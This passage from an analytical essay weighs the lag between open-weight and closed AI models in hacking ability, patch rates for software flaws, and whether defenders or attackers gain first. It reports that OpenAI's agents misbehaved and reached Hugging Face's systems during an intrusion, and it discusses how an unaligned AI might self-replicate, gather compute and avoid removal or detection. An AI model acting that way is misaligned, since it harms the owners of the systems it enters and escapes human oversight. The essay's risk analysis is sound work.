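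Later tests do not show the gap disappearing. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that CAISI and AISI found Kimi K3, a later open-weight model, ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading US models.

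The following table puts the openings with known lengths beside AISI's range.

| Opening | Approximate length | Compared with a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's partial training pause in August | 2 weeks | Shorter |
| Median time for an organisation to patch a flaw | 43 days | Shorter |
| Misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents before the intrusion was over | More than 2 months | Shorter |
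| At least 61% of flaws reported to open-source projects by 22 May | More than 5 months | Within the range |

A system that had to wait for open-weight models to catch up would miss most of these openings. The backlog of software flaws is the exception. If a closed model found a set of flaws and organisations fixed half of the remaining ones every 43 days, 14% would still be open when an equally capable open-weight model appeared four months later, or 3% if it appeared after seven months. The open-source figures suggest a much slower decline for some software, which would leave far more flaws for the later model to find.

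A late system may also be able to use an opening without matching the leading model. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four months behind could manage tasks about 55% as long as the leading model's, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. That could still be enough to exploit a known flaw on an unpatched machine. This calculation assumes that leading and trailing models improve at the same steady rate, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend.

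Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent would appear between early August and early November. AISI warned against reading its results as a forecast of when open-weight models will match such a large jump. It said defenders have a short time to prepare and should not count on the longer end of the range.

### Whether defenders or attackers gain first

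The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* argues that defenders have "at least a temporary advantage". It cites a Google report that monthly disclosures of software flaws roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws found. Defenders can use AI to search old code that people had no time to inspect, and every flaw they repair makes later attacks harder.

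That percentage is less reassuring when the total is large. The US national database gained nearly 17,500 flaws in October, according to calculations the International Business Times relayed from Yahoo Finance. At 0.2%, hackers would exploit about 35 of those, and one may be enough to enter an important system. The percentage could also rise as AI makes attacks easier, since a shortage of skilled attackers may be one reason most flaws go unused.

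Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open-weight models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July intrusion, and that he believes the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated. He argues that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot, and that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

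Delangue's experience shows that an open-weight model can help a capable AI company respond to an attack, but not how a hospital with a small technical staff would fare. Papadatos is right about the difference in speed, but some defenders can change faster than a hospital. Hugging Face, for example, closed a route into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved.

The patching figures suggest that recovery depends heavily on who owns the software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that its customers used another model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, which is around 30 times the rate for the open-source backlog. The customers were mostly repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a longer process of reporting and review. The two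 sets of flaws may also have differed in difficulty.

Anthropic accepts part of both arguments. It expects AI to make software much safer eventually, because developers will catch flaws before release, but warns of greater risk until then, while people find flaws faster than they patch them. Its policy is to give defenders access first, and in October it expanded a programme that offers vetted professionals its most capable models with fewer restrictions on security work.

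Early access helps only if defenders install patches for the flaws they find before attackers can find the same flaws. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations might shorten the delay by using AI to find and patch flaws in the software they run, including other companies' products, without waiting for the supplier. In ecological terms, this would be like residents recapturing resources faster. However, an organisation that alters a supplier's code risks breaking it.

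On this evidence, defenders who control their own code and can update it quickly may well gain first. Attackers have better prospects than defenders where maintainers are overloaded or users install patches late. An average across all organisations would hide that difference, just as an average across the Great Basin would hide the difference between sites with and without surviving perennials. Attackers can also choose their targets, and will tend to look for the slowest defenders.

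### No established newcomer

None of the accounts of these four episodes describes a late unaligned system that established itself. Human attackers exploited the software flaws, and the agents that reached Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. No report of the training pauses or the growth in computing capacity identifies an independent AI system that took up the unused resources and kept them.

Some of the abilities such a system would need are improving. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI has measured fast increases in models' performance on tests related to self-replication, or copying themselves to other machines. A system that established itself outside a test would also have to keep obtaining computing power and avoid removal, so its early success, like a seedling's on bare ground, would not show that it could last.

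The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. OpenAI missed warnings for weeks inside its own research environment, where it had more access to records than an outside investigator would. A system hiding on other people's machines might be harder to notice, especially if it used little computing power. But a large population of active agents would need processors, credentials and money, and each of these would give investigators a chance to detect them.

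To test whether upheaval creates openings, investigators would need records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. Suppose defenders detect ten unauthorised AI systems in a quiet month and twenty in a month of crisis. The crisis may have made entry easier, or more systems may have tried to enter. If 100 tried in the quiet month and 200 in the crisis, the success rate stayed the same. If 100 tried in each month, it doubled. Monitoring staff may also have been too busy during the crisis to notice half of the systems that entered. In that case forty entered, and the success rate doubled in the first example and quadrupled in the second.
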